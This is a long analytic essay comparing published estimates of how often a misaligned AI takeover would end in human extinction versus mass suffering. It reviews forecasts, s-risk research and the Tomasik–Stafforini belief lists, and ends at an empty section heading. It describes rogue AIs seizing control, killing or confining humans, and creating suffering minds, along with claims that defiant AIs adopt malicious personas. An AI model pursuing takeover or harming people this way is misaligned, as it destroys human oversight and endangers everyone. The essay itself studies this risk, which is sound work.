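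Levin also thinks that analysts wrongly expect a rogue superintelligence to be extremely rational. When current AI systems defy people, he says, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or "self-consciously malicious" persona. He concludes that some misaligned AIs might try to kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed their own interests. If he is right, Greenblatt's billionths are less reassuring, because they matter only to an AI that weighs what it would gain and lose. A malicious AI might also prefer to keep people alive and hurt them. Levin doesn't estimate how often that would happen, and in his zoo the victims would fall in the same 29% as the dead.

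### Others who divide the outcomes

One reader replied to Christiano with rough estimates of 24% for takeover, 31% for doom in total, 36% for things turning out fine, and 33% for a future that fits none of the other categories. The reader thought many humans would end up "living pretty reasonable lives" in about half the takeovers, and so put the chance of everyone dying at 15–20%. Subtracting half of the 24% from the 31% gives 19%, but this is the chance of everyone dying only if no one survives in misery in the remaining cases. Futures with such survivors might belong in the 33%, but the reader doesn't say so.

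In 2023 Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who co-founded the research organisation Rethink Priorities, published a very tentative forecast for the end of 2100. He gave 9% to a world controlled by an unaligned rogue AI and a separate 1% to human extinction caused by such an AI. Extinction therefore makes up about a tenth of his rogue AI outcomes, well below the quarter in Greenblatt's estimate. A reader asked whether, in the other cases, the AI was taking decades to wipe humans out, had kept some as uploads, or partly shared human values. The forecast covers a single date, so it doesn't show whether the people alive then are safe or the AI just hasn't killed them yet.

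Wildeford's list includes a category for mass suffering, to which he gave 6%. It covers futures that are good for humans but in which society causes some other moral disaster, such as "widespread abuse of digital minds" or widespread factory farming. No rogue AI has taken over in these futures, so the figure doesn't estimate suffering after a takeover. He also didn't divide the 6% between digital minds and farm animals. He warned that forecasts more than 75 years ahead are very hard to make and that his views were still changing.

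Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, also separated extinction from loss of control, using the history of other species. He asked what share of species die out when a newly capable species appears, and what share of the existing species' resources the newcomer takes. For extinction, his evidence included the large animals that disappeared shortly after humans arrived, projected losses of mammal species, and island birds exposed to invasive mammals. The results ranged from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.69%. The comparison is rough, since no species has ever been built by another. It also counts chickens as survivors, although humans keep billions of them in factory farms. A low extinction rate among animals under human control is therefore compatible with a great deal of suffering.

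*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes the most optimistic case about survivors' lives. It predicts that humanity will probably lose control for good, but that people will be free to live as well as fairly meagre resources allow if AIs endorse human welfare at least slightly. The remaining dangers it names are catastrophic harm at the start and total extinction. The argument resembles Greenblatt's, but it also depends on the AI's faint concern covering people's welfare as well as their survival, because an AI that cared only about having humans around could keep them alive in misery.

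### What the splits imply about torment

The percentages in this table assume that a takeover happens. Those for Christiano, Levin and Wildeford come from dividing their unconditional figures.

| Forecaster | Everyone dies | Some or all survive | Where torment would fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt (original) | About 25% | About 75% | Partly within "death", partly outside it |
| Christiano | No figure (most people die in about 50%) | No figure | Not separated |
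| Levin | Up to 78%, including zoos | At least 22% | Possibly with extinction, in the zoos |
| Wildeford | About 10% | About 90% | Not separated |

The forecasters define takeover and death differently, so these rows aren't exactly comparable. Several forecasters expect humans to survive a substantial share of takeovers, but they disagree widely about how large that share is. None of the rows contains a probability of torment. Subtracting the probability of extinction from 100% doesn't produce one, because the remainder also covers neglect, comfortable zoos and lives much like present ones.

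The survival figures still affect the comparison with extinction. Suppose that 1% of takeovers with survivors end in torment, a number invented for illustration. Extinction would then be about 33 times as likely as torment on Greenblatt's original split (0.25 against 0.0075) and 11 times as likely on Wildeford's (0.10 against 0.009). For torment to be as likely as extinction, it would have to happen in a third of takeovers with survivors on Greenblatt's numbers, but in only a ninth on Wildeford's. Higher survival estimates therefore make the comparison depend more on what the survivors' lives are like, which none of these forecasters has estimated.

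## The view of suffering-risk researchers: rarer than extinction, but not negligible

Two organisations have written most about the question that Greenblatt, Christiano and the other forecasters left open: the Center on Long-Term Risk (formerly the Foundational Research Institute) and the Center for Reducing Suffering, which Tobias Baumann co-founded. No numerical probability of mass suffering after an AI takeover turned up in either organisation's publications. Their researchers mostly describe the likelihood in words, and only Max Daniel and Anthony DiGiovanni compare it directly with the likelihood of extinction.

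### Several unlikely routes added together

In a 2016 Center on Long-Term Risk paper, Althaus and Gloor called the probability of astronomical suffering "significant", though hard to assess. They didn't compare it with the probability of extinction. They were answering people who expected future happiness to outweigh future suffering by many orders of magnitude. Their main argument is that although each scenario for such suffering may be improbable, the chance that at least one happens "may be fairly high".

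Suppose there are ten routes to an s-risk and each has a 1% chance (both numbers are invented). If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. If they all happen together or not at all, the chance is still 1%. And if each route has only a 0.01% chance, the chance of at least one is about 0.1% even if they are independent. So the argument works only for someone who already thinks the individual routes aren't too unlikely. Many of the routes also aren't independent, because worker minds and simulated people can suffer only if digital minds can.

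Althaus and Gloor apply the argument to extremely powerful agents with alien values and no compassion, which is close to asking how likely mass suffering is after an AI takeover. Such an AI would need to find only one useful action that involves vast suffering, and it would take that action for even a slight benefit. They cite Darwinian evolution as weak supporting evidence, since it also has no concern for anyone's welfare and produced enormous numbers of suffering wild animals. But an AI could also drive people extinct in many ways, so counting the ways raises the probability of both suffering and extinction without showing that the two probabilities are close.

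The same paper gives psychological reasons why people might underestimate s-risks. They tend to expect good things to happen to them and to avoid thinking about horrible possibilities. Preventing extinction also appeals to their wish to save themselves and their families, whereas the victims of an s-risk may be strange minds in the distant future. These biases are plausible, but they don't show how far off anyone's estimate is. People who choose to work on s-risks presumably found the idea more convincing than most people do, which could lead them to overestimate the risk.

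### Daniel's comparison with extinction

Daniel made the boldest comparison in his 2017 talk to effective altruists, arguing that s-risks are "not much more unlikely than AI-related extinction risk". He ended the argument by comparing s-risks with existential risk instead, which is a stronger claim because existential risks also include disasters that humanity survives, but he returned to extinction in his closing summary. He also made a weaker claim, that anyone who worries about existential risk from AI but not about s-risks bears the burden of proof.

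He expected his audience to find it absurd, as he had at first, to worry about suffering on a cosmic scale when people can't even travel to Mars yet. He answered that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they underestimate events that have never happened. This is a good reason to distrust a feeling of absurdity. But human extinction has never happened either, so correcting for the bias could raise both estimates and leave their ratio unchanged.

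Daniel also denied that he was repeating Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to obey God. Pascal relied on one ancient collection of books, which gave him no good grounds for thinking its hell more probable than any other. Daniel thinks people can reason about s-risks from scientific theories and general knowledge of the world, and so can judge some futures more likely than others, though still with great uncertainty.

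The other objection Daniel considered resembles Yudkowsky's point that torment is a small target. A universe full of suffering is a rather specific outcome, so it might seem to require someone who wants it. Daniel agreed that such people or AIs are rare. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would create an AI whose ultimate goal was suffering, or that humans would deliberately create large numbers of suffering AIs, and he said evil intent accounts for "only a tiny part" of the problem. He put much more weight on accidents and on conflict between agents who don't want suffering for its own sake. He pointed out that most wars, like factory farming, did not come about because someone wanted the suffering.

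One of his accidents could happen without an AI takeover. The first artificial minds that can feel might be unable to use written language, so people could create huge numbers of them and make them suffer without noticing. His s-risks include some that humans cause while still in control, so his comparison doesn't estimate how likely mass suffering is after a takeover.

Even if Daniel is right that worrying about s-risks requires no technology beyond what people concerned about AI already discuss, that doesn't make s-risks about as likely as extinction. A superintelligent AI could kill everyone whether or not machines can feel, but most of the s-risks he describes require machines that can. Greenblatt originally guessed that 25% of takeovers end in extinction, so s-risks would have to follow 12.5% of takeovers to be half as likely. If suffering depends on digital minds, and there is a 50%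 chance that they can suffer, then AIs would have to make them suffer on a cosmic scale in a quarter of the takeovers where that is possible. Researchers who think suffering is a common by-product of useful work might accept that figure, but someone who expects AIs to use painless machines wouldn't.

### Baumann's modest threshold

Baumann has mostly defended a weaker claim. His 2017 introduction to the subject for the Center for Reducing Suffering has the heading "S-risks are not extremely unlikely", and in his FAQ from the same year he argues that their probability isn't negligible. He doesn't compare it with the probability of extinction. He thinks a non-negligible chance of a bad outcome is enough, and that someone can believe there is such a chance and still think a future without suffering is quite possible.

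His reasons include Althaus and Gloor's point about adding up routes, but he gives particular weight to routes that nobody has thought of. He finds it plausible that unforeseen scenarios make up a significant fraction of s-risks. This makes it harder to dismiss the whole category by refuting known scenarios one at a time, but it doesn't indicate how likely the unknown ones are.

His main precedent is factory farming, which he cites against the hope that better technology will let people who care at least a little about suffering get rid of it. To produce meat for millions, people chose an efficient method that happened to involve immense suffering, even though most of them cared about animals to some degree. He adds that this hope doesn't apply to suffering caused by malice or escalating conflict.

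Factory farming is a less direct precedent for an AI takeover. Farmers use animals because animals already exist and grow meat cheaply, and those animals can feel pain. An AI designing its own workers could leave out the capacity for pain if that were easy to do. Factory farming shows what happens when an agent indifferent to suffering finds that the most efficient method is painful, but not how often that would be the case for a superintelligence.

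Baumann still made much the same claim in his 2022 book *Avoiding the Worst*. According to Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, its argument starts from the premise that s-risks are not negligible and that present actions could make them more or less likely. Baumann's s-risks can also come from malevolent dictators or from spreading wildlife to other planets, so showing that AI takeovers rarely lead to suffering would not be enough to refute his claim about s-risks in general.

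### Flawed futures and hellish ones

In 2018, Lukas Gloor came closer than his colleagues to giving a number, though it was for a very good future rather than for mass suffering. He guessed that a civilization that settles space and achieves nearly as much happiness as possible, perhaps with some suffering, is about 40 times less likely than the wide range of futures in which settling space leads to much less happiness. His own reasoning suggested a ratio closer to 100, but he lowered it because other people were more optimistic.

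Gloor's other futures include mediocre and fairly good ones as well as terrible ones, so this doesn't give the odds of an excellent future against a terrible one. His example of a terrible future is a vast population of which 90% suffer moderately and 10% suffer severely or unbearably, with little or no happiness anywhere. He thought outcomes that bad or worse were "also very rare", because most futures with a lot of suffering would contain some happiness too.

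He took a different view of s-risks in general. A future in which 99% of an astronomical population flourishes and 1% suffers greatly contains an s-risk by his definition, and he thought it "pretty likely" that s-risks and a great deal of happiness would occur together. S-risks can therefore be fairly common in his view even though hellish universes are rare. (He also used a 10% chance of astronomical suffering in one illustration. He invented it to show how to compare two interventions, so it isn't a forecast.)

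A reader later asked Gloor whether anyone had tried to assign even rough probabilities to the outcomes on his map of s-risks. Gloor replied, "Not in any principled way, no." He added that very good outcomes seem much more likely than very bad ones, because a future civilization would bring about the good ones on purpose, while the very bad ones would require things to go wrong in very specific ways. Yudkowsky made a similar argument about small targets.

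Gloor's reason for optimism depends on someone wanting a good future, and after a takeover by misaligned AI, perhaps nobody in charge would. He expected futures under uncompassionate AIs to contain vast amounts of both happiness and suffering because they would contain so much goal-directed activity. He focused most on suffering as a by-product of that activity, in worker minds and in simulations of evolution. He thought it might be especially common where several AIs compete, because an AI that must constantly predict and react to rivals may need parts that can feel. He expected most near misses to involve no more suffering than an ordinary takeover, though the worst of them could be worse than the average s-risk.

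Gloor also distinguished extinction by AI from extinction by other means. If a pandemic killed everyone, Earth-originating life would probably never settle space or cause suffering there. If an AI killed everyone, it would probably settle space itself, so on this view human extinction caused by AI does nothing to prevent an s-risk.

### What DiGiovanni means by the worst

In an undated guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk, written in 2023 or later judging by the works it cites, DiGiovanni states that "the worst s-risks seem much less likely" than, for example, human extinction. He mentions two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable, which are that there is no direct evidence of them and that most intelligent agents have reason to shape the future towards goals other than suffering. But he argues that technological progress could enable powerful agents to cause far more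 suffering if they ever had a reason to, even if they didn't want the suffering itself.

Daniel and DiGiovanni are probably talking about different events, which would explain why their claims seem to conflict. Daniel's claim covers all s-risks, while DiGiovanni's summary covers only the worst. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of extinction from AI is 10%, the chance of any s-risk is 8%, and the chance of the worst kind is 0.1%. Then s-risks are not much less likely than extinction, but the worst ones are a hundred times less likely than extinction. Gloor's view is roughly similar, with many flawed futures and few hellish ones.

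Daniel compares s-risks with extinction caused by AI, whereas DiGiovanni compares them with human extinction from any cause, which is more likely because it includes events such as pandemics. Their thresholds also differ, because DiGiovanni uses the relative definition of an s-risk and Daniel uses the absolute one.

Some disagreement probably remains. When DiGiovanni lists reasons for thinking s-risks improbable, he refers to s-risks in general, not only the worst ones. He also treats the lack of direct evidence as a reason for a low estimate, whereas Daniel treats the lack of precedent as a reason to distrust low estimates. Both can be right, because a person can reasonably think an unprecedented event unlikely and still suspect that their estimate is too low. But Daniel was introducing the idea to newcomers who might dismiss it, while DiGiovanni was explaining what could weaken the case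 for working on it. DiGiovanni's view is the better guide to how likely the most extreme outcomes are compared with extinction, because it counts against his own cause.

He doesn't rank the routes by probability. He reports a hypothesis that the most likely foreseeable cause is advanced technology controlled by agents willing to cause massive suffering in pursuit of their goals, whether or not they intend the suffering. That covers indifferent AIs as well as cruel ones. He thinks AI is the key technology because an AI that beat its rivals could fix its goals in place for a very long time.

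No source found from 2025 or 2026 makes the comparison more precise. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes the organisation's aim as addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI, and most of its current work follows two agendas. One covers bargaining between AI systems and ways to make all sides better off than they would otherwise be, and the other covers malicious characters that language models can adopt. No likelihood figure was found in descriptions of its work from those years. The choice of agendas doesn't show which routes to suffering the researchers consider most likely, because they may study a less likely one if they think they can do more about it.

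The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*, an undated essay at the top of the organisation's posts on s-risks, still makes Baumann's modest claim. It concedes that "we cannot calculate the precise probability of an s-risk", but argues that the chance is too high to neglect. It cites the many ways an s-risk could come about and the historical precedents, but emphasises population size. If a civilisation had $10^{25}$ members, a disaster that reached one in a billion of them would have $10^{16}$ victims, over a million times the number of people alive now. An s-risk could therefore occur in a large enough population even if nearly everyone in it lived well.

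### A small chance of something vast

These researchers don't need a precise probability because they multiply an outcome's probability by its size. This gives its expected value, the average result if the same gamble could be repeated many times.

Take a 5% chance of extinction, which would kill the eight billion people now alive, and a one in 100,000 chance of an s-risk with $10^{25}$ victims. Althaus and Gloor use $10^{25}$ as an example of an s-risk's size, and the probabilities are invented. The expected numbers of victims are:

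- extinction: 0.05 × 8 × 10⁹ = 4 × 10⁸
- s-risk: 0.00001 × 10²⁵ = 10²⁰

The s-risk is 250 billion times larger, even if a life of severe suffering counts as no worse than a death. If it were a billion times less likely, its expected harm would still be 250 times larger. Someone who accepts this way of counting therefore doesn't need to know whether the probability is 1% or 0.001%. Gloor likewise told the reader who asked him for probabilities that people who care mainly about suffering would act on quite a low probability, and that he imagined disagreements about priorities were seldom about how likely the scenarios were.

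DiGiovanni puts the argument slightly differently. He expects that moving a worst-case future towards a typical one would prevent many times more suffering than moving a typical future towards one without suffering. This holds only if a few causes that people can influence now account for much of the suffering to come. The Center for Reducing Suffering summarises Baumann as concluding that worst-case outcomes "may well dominate" expected suffering, but that it was unclear to what extent. Another post on the organisation's site warns that even if a few catastrophes are far worse than the rest, most expected suffering need not come from one or a few sources.

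The calculation still gives a large answer when the probability is one in a hundred trillion, and many people think the reasoning has gone wrong by that point. Philosophers illustrate the problem with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for 100 dollars and promises to pay back an infinite amount tomorrow. The promise is almost certainly a lie, but if there is any chance it is true, the expected gain is infinite.

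One response to Pascal's mugging is to ignore extremely small probabilities. The Center for Reducing Suffering grants that this might be sensible, though any cut-off seems arbitrary, and argues that s-risks would be above a reasonable cut-off. In the Sentientism podcast episode *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*, Baumann said he wouldn't think of s-risks as a Pascal's mugging, because a moral catastrophe larger than factory farming doesn't seem far-fetched to him.

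According to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million, so risks at least that probable shouldn't be dismissed as too unlikely to matter. By that standard, "not negligible" covers a very wide range of probabilities. If extinction is 5% likely, an s-risk with a 4% chance and one with a one in a million chance are both rarer than extinction and both worth taking seriously, but extinction is 1.25 times as likely as the first and 50,000 times as likely as the second. Nobody at either organisation has shown that the probability of an s-risk is above one in a million, though their arguments make a lower figure hard to defend unless one is almost certain that digital minds can't suffer.

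### The chance of vast happiness

Multiplying probability by scale can also favour preventing extinction. If humanity survives, it might fill the universe with happy people, and a small chance of that could outweigh a small chance of vast suffering. Althaus and Gloor call this a valid concern. An extinction that ended all life from Earth would kill eight billion people and prevent every happy life that might have followed.

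Suppose that, if humanity avoids extinction, there is a 10% chance of a future with $10^{35}$ happy beings and a 0.1% chance of one with $10^{35}$ beings in severe suffering, and that other futures are too small to matter. These probabilities are invented. On average there are then $10^{34}$ happy beings and $10^{32}$ suffering ones, so whether survival is good on balance depends on whether 100 happy lives outweigh one life of severe suffering.

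| Happy lives needed to outweigh one of severe suffering | Expected value of survival, in happy lives |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | About +10³⁴ |
| 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −9 × 10³⁴ |

Baumann's FAQ describes a similar test, which he credits to Althaus. It multiplies the ratio of expected future suffering to expected future happiness by the weight one gives to suffering. A high product favours working on s-risks, and a low one favours preventing extinction. The ratio here is 0.01, so the two priorities balance at a weight of 100. Gloor thought that in practice a view would put preventing bad futures first if it made extreme suffering roughly 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as important as extreme happiness. He told readers to treat such numbers with a lot of caution, partly because there is no natural unit for comparing happiness and suffering.

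Some prominent effective altruists told Althaus and Gloor privately that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering in the future. Althaus and Gloor thought this ratio was far too high. If a happy future had a 50% chance, the ratio would require a suffering future of the same size to have less than a one in two million chance. They doubted that anyone could justify such confidence about the distant future, given what happened to animals in the past and how many possibilities nobody has imagined. They still expected more happiness than suffering, plausibly quite a bit more. But they thought the median future was less likely than the average to be good, because most of the expected happiness came from a few unlikely futures with an enormous amount of it.

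Their moral answer is that happiness may not easily make up for severe suffering, or may not make up for it at all. DiGiovanni describes several such views, including one on which creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy person is at best neutral. He accepts that classical utilitarians, who give equal weight to happiness and suffering, may put a flourishing future first if s-risks are improbable enough. He says the low probability of the worst s-risks limits the value of working on them for people who expect the future to be very good. That low probability matters far less to people who give suffering much more weight than happiness.

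The researchers also argue that bad futures may be easier to prevent than good ones are to achieve. Althaus and Gloor compare a utopia to a bull's-eye because so many things have to go right at once. Avoiding the worst futures might require only, for example, that AIs don't threaten each other with mass suffering, which is a much narrower task than making them share human values. Few people work on preventing these futures, so the best opportunities may still be open. This argument is about where effort does the most good, so it can be correct even if s-risks are very rare. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear whether s-risks are easier to reduce.

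The argument from vast happiness changes after a takeover, because the AIs have already prevented the future that humans would have chosen. Any happiness that remains is accidental or depends on what the AIs want. Althaus and Gloor admit that indifferent AIs could create happy minds as by-products, as well as suffering ones. They expect happy minds to be less common, because people's ideas of what is valuable are complicated, and they think fewer arrangements of matter would count as highly valuable than as some form of strong suffering.

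That makes accidental suffering more likely than accidental happiness of a kind people would value highly, if the AI's choices have nothing to do with either. Gloor's later remark that very good outcomes are much more likely than very bad ones is consistent with this, because he was thinking of a civilization that tries to bring about good ones. Optimism about the future in general therefore gives little reassurance about a future under misaligned AIs.

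## Tomasik and Stafforini: the same questions, opposite answers

Althaus and Gloor give no number for how often indifferent AIs would cause suffering by accident. Brian Tomasik, whose essays on future suffering the Center on Long-Term Risk also publishes, gives numbers for two related questions in *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, a list of propositions with his probability for each. His friend Pablo Stafforini answered nearly the same list in 2015 and gave very different probabilities for the propositions about future suffering.

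Stafforini writes in *My beliefs* that, to avoid being influenced by Tomasik's answers, he copied the list into a spreadsheet, deleted Tomasik's numbers and reordered the rows alphabetically. He looked at Tomasik's answers only after recording all of his own, and then changed none of his own. Both men have since revised their lists. Stafforini's revision, *My beliefs, updated*, gives his views as of November 2020. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do whatever a human mind can.

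| Proposition | Tomasik, 2015 | Tomasik, revised | Stafforini, 2015 | Stafforini, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-controlled AGI would result in less expected suffering than uncontrolled AGI | 65% | 52% | 5% | 5% |
| Human-inspired colonisation of space would cause net suffering | 71% | 72% | 1% | 10% |
| Nothing about consciousness is left to explain once science has explained its physical functions (type-A physicalism) | 75% | 69% | 25% | 10% |

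Tomasik warns that a few of his probabilities come from careful thought but most are "just quick intuitive guesses about somewhat vague propositions". Stafforini later said online that he put very little weight on his 2015 answers and no longer endorsed the 1%. In his 2020 list he also rated how well each belief would survive further thought, and gave both answers about suffering a "highish" rating.

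The wording of the first proposition has also changed. In 2015 it was about what each man would believe after thinking about the problem for another ten years. Tomasik has dropped that clause and Stafforini has kept it, so the 52% and the 5% are estimates for slightly different propositions, though the change is probably too small to explain the 47-point gap.

### What the 52% measures

Tomasik gives a 52% probability that we should expect less suffering if humans control AGI than if they don't. This is not the probability that an AI takeover produces suffering, and that probability can't be derived from it. Someone could give the same answer while being sure that both futures would be full of suffering, or while thinking that both would contain almost none.

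Expected suffering is an average, so a rare disaster can account for most of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an uncontrolled AI has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of suffering and otherwise causes none, while a human-controlled AI is certain to cause 5 units. Expected suffering is then 10 units for the uncontrolled AI and 5 for the human-controlled one, even though the uncontrolled AI has a 99% chance of causing none.

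Stafforini thinks uncontrolled AGI "will likely result in no suffering at all", whereas human-controlled AGI would result in some suffering and much more happiness. He doesn't put a number on "likely", and we can't get one by subtracting his 5% from 100%. His answer also assumes that the exceptions, which he doesn't discuss, aren't bad enough to dominate the average. If an uncontrolled AI caused no suffering nine times out of ten, but in the tenth case caused more than ten times as much as a human-controlled AI would, it would still cause more suffering on average.

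Stafforini isn't recommending a takeover either. He thinks happiness counts as much as suffering of the same intensity, so he considers a future with some suffering and far more happiness much better than an empty one. Tomasik gives 90% of the altruistic part of his values to a form of negative utilitarianism that aims to prevent extreme suffering, and for him the first proposition largely determines whether human control of AI is desirable.

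In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding cites the 52% to illustrate that there is no consensus on whether a human-controlled future would be better or worse in terms of suffering. But one person's near-even odds show only that he is unsure, which is weak evidence about a consensus. Tomasik and Stafforini's disagreement would have illustrated the point better.

### Tomasik's tally for the two futures

Tomasik's fullest comparison is in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. He argues that a rogue AI would fill space with digital life, including some minds whose goals people would recognise as morally important. He is responding to the popular idea that such an AI would end suffering by killing all life on Earth and destroying any life on the planets it mined. He also expects it to have less empathy than humans, since it has no history of parenting.

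He then assigned each future made-up amounts of suffering in arbitrary units, negative for suffering caused and positive for suffering prevented. He didn't add them up, so the totals here are simple sums.

| Source | Typical rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker programs and other subprocesses | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Projects that humans would find crazy or extreme | −10 | none given |
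| Unknown physics that allows a larger or longer-lasting universe | −100 | −70 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | none given | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | none given | −15 |
| Wild nature, preserved or simulated | none given | −3.2 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | none given | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Human empathy should make experiments less cruel, but people also want things that a paperclip-making AI doesn't, such as pleasure and meaning. They may run enormous numbers of conscious simulations to get them, and some of those could contain horrors. Tomasik thinks humans are both more empathetic and more sadistic than most AIs would be.

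On these figures, the human-inspired future contains about 9% more suffering. But elsewhere in the essay, Tomasik says that a first guess may favour the human-inspired AI, and that controlled AI "seems more likely good than bad". The essay has gone through several updates, which might explain the mismatch. The 9% margin is too small to mean much, because lowering the figure for valued simulations from 100 to 80 would reverse the order, and Tomasik says the whole analysis has "huge error bars".

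Nearly half of the rogue AI's total comes from the possibility that it finds a way to enlarge the universe or make it last longer. An AI that wanted less of something, such as cancer, would prefer a smaller universe. For that AI, Tomasik would change the −100 for this possibility to perhaps +50, making its total −60. He guesses that such AIs are less common than those that want more of something, but doesn't know by how much.

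These estimates can't be converted into a probability of mass suffering. Tomasik's −100 is an average, so it could reflect a small chance of vast suffering or a large chance of moderate suffering. But it does imply that he expects a good deal of suffering from a typical rogue AI, whereas Stafforini expects none in the likely case.

He also says that a near miss outside human control might be worse than an AI with random goals. He considers the comparison so unsettled that he scored research on it 10 out of 10 for people who want to reduce suffering, against 4 out of 10 for work on controlling AI. He listed no drawbacks to the research.

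### Two meanings of "net suffering"

The 72% estimate is for colonisation by humans or by descendants who keep something like human values, so it mostly describes what might happen without an AI takeover.

Tomasik's original 71% puzzled Stafforini, who had read "net suffering" as suffering that outweighs happiness. He thought that outcome quite unlikely because the agents shaping the future would strongly prefer happiness and would have driven most other sentient species extinct. He wondered whether Tomasik meant only that there would be more suffering than before colonisation, which Stafforini considered "virtually certain" and put at 99%. He later withdrew both this figure and the 1%.

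Tomasik now defines "net suffering" at the top of his list. An action causes net suffering if it causes more suffering than it prevents, regardless of its effect on happiness. He has reworded the proposition to match. Suppose there would be 1 unit of suffering without colonisation, and 100 units of suffering and 10,000 of happiness with it. Colonisation would then cause net suffering on Tomasik's definition but not on Stafforini's reading, so the 71% and the 1% could both have been reasonable.

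Stafforini's 99% compares the future with the past, so it doesn't answer Tomasik's question either. Tomasik compares the future with what would happen if Earth's descendants didn't colonise space. In that case, aliens might colonise the same region and cause suffering of their own, which is one of his main reasons for being unsure. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, last updated 2019), he gives about a 70% chance that colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduces, and about a 30% chance of the reverse.

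Suppose colonisation under human values causes 0.5 units of suffering and colonisation by aliens causes 1 unit. Suppose also a 50% chance that uncompassionate forces take over Earth's colonisation, making it as bad as the aliens'. Let $P$ be the chance that aliens would colonise if Earth's descendants didn't.

- Expected suffering from Earth's colonisation: $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$
- Expected suffering if Earth's descendants stay at home: $P \times 1 = P$

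Colonisation from Earth reduces suffering only if $P$ is above 75%, and Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident about aliens. He then varies how much harm a rogue AI does, assuming that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control of their AI. Even if rogue AIs caused no suffering, as Stafforini expects, $P$ would have to be above 50% for colonisation to reduce suffering.

The 50% for uncompassionate forces is an illustration, although Tomasik thinks it may well be too low. It includes futures in which competition gradually erodes human values without any AI seizing power, so it isn't an estimate of AI takeover. In this example an uncompassionate future is twice as bad as a humane one, whereas in his item-by-item tally the rogue AI came out slightly better. This inconsistency fits his 52% confidence in the ranking.

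He also discusses an AI with alien goals in the older essay, where he thinks it "mildly likely" that something like a paperclip maker takes over the Earth. He says this would "maybe" reduce suffering by wiping out wild animals on other planets, but thinks the AI's own research and workers could involve suffering. He thinks some such AIs might cause significantly more suffering than a friendly AI, and others less.

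Tomasik has since answered the question as Stafforini read it. In an online discussion, he said he might give a probability of slightly less than 50% that colonisation would create more suffering than happiness, as a typical classical utilitarian would measure them. He started from the idea that a random collection of minds is as likely to contain more suffering as more happiness. He thought a fairly egalitarian or altruistic future could be happy overall, but he also pointed to the many societies in which a few people have oppressed everyone else, and to animals, whose suffering is largely ignored.

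On the same reading, the answers are a little under 50% and 10%. Tomasik and Stafforini still disagree about whether powerful agents will look after anyone else's happiness, but their disagreement is much smaller than 72% against 10% suggests.

In another exchange, Tomasik gave a probability of about 65% that colonisation by any intelligence from Earth would be bad on balance for someone who cares only about suffering. He expected that intelligence to be "pretty weird relative to human values". The 65% figure is probably the closest he has come to an estimate for takeover, but it also covers human-run futures. I found no estimate from him for takeover alone.

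### Whether an AI's minds would count as suffering

Clarifying "net suffering" does not resolve the dispute over the first proposition because, as Stafforini says, he and Tomasik disagree about which systems can suffer. He describes Tomasik's position as "radically subjectivist", meaning that something counts as suffering roughly to the degree that people decide to care about it. On that position, the AI's subordinate programs could suffer if their goals and reactions were enough like an animal's. Stafforini thinks pleasant and unpleasant experiences are real features of the natural world, regardless of what people decide to care about.

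Tomasik judges how conscious a system is mainly by what it does, not what it is made of. He calls it chauvinistic to deny morally relevant consciousness to an agent with far more general intelligence than a human, and thinks even present-day computers deserve a tiny bit of moral concern. He also gives 30% of his concern about suffering to frustrated preferences rather than painful experience, whereas Stafforini gave them 1% in 2015. If frustrated preferences count, an AI's servants could suffer by failing at their tasks, even if they felt nothing like pain.

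Tomasik's weighting of small minds could add to this. He treats the suffering of an animal with $N$ neurons as roughly proportional to $N^{2/5}$, which makes a human's suffering about 11 times as bad as a rat's and 240 times as bad as a fruit fly's. If the same rule applied to programs, replacing one large mind with a thousand minds a thousandth of its size would multiply the possible suffering by $1000^{3/5}$, about 63. An AI that divided its work among vast numbers of simple agents could then cause a great deal of suffering. With an exponent of 1 the division would make no difference, and Tomasik says his choice of exponent changes a lot.

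Stafforini is somewhat persuaded by the philosopher David Chalmers's arguments for dualism, the view that consciousness is something beyond physical processes. But dualism alone doesn't rule out conscious machines, and Chalmers thinks a computer with the same functional organisation as a brain would be conscious. Stafforini would need a further reason to expect no consciousness in an uncontrolled AI's machinery, and his short comment doesn't give one. Tomasik gives a partial reason in suggesting that a paperclip maker's finished factories might run mechanically, with only a few intelligent supervisors.

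*My Answers to the Big Questions* (Anthis 2021, last updated in March 2026) is a third list, partly inspired by the other two. Jacy Anthis gives 67% to artificial consciousness emerging as AI becomes more capable, and 70% to AGI not leading to the extinction of human society. The 70% implies a 30% chance of extinction, but that is conditional on AGI being built, not on a takeover, and he intends the figure only to gesture at a vague idea. His list has no proposition comparing suffering under controlled and uncontrolled AI.

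## Would suffering serve an AI's other goals?

Neither Tomasik nor Stafforini assumes that a typical rogue AI would want anyone to suffer. They disagree about how much suffering it would cause, partly because they disagree about whether minds that can suffer would be useful to it. The fullest discussion of that question is Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017). Its abstract describes s-risks as "of a comparable severity and probability as risks of extinction". Daniel made a similar claim in a talk that year, but he, Sotala and Gloor all worked with the same organisation, so the paper's estimate adds little independent evidence.

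Sotala and Gloor don't estimate the probability of either mass suffering or extinction after an AI takeover. They argue that mass suffering could come about in several plausible ways, some of which don't involve a takeover, such as people using new technology for cruelty. How far their argument applies to takeovers depends on how plausible it is that a merely indifferent AI would cause suffering in each of these ways.

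### Workers that feel pain

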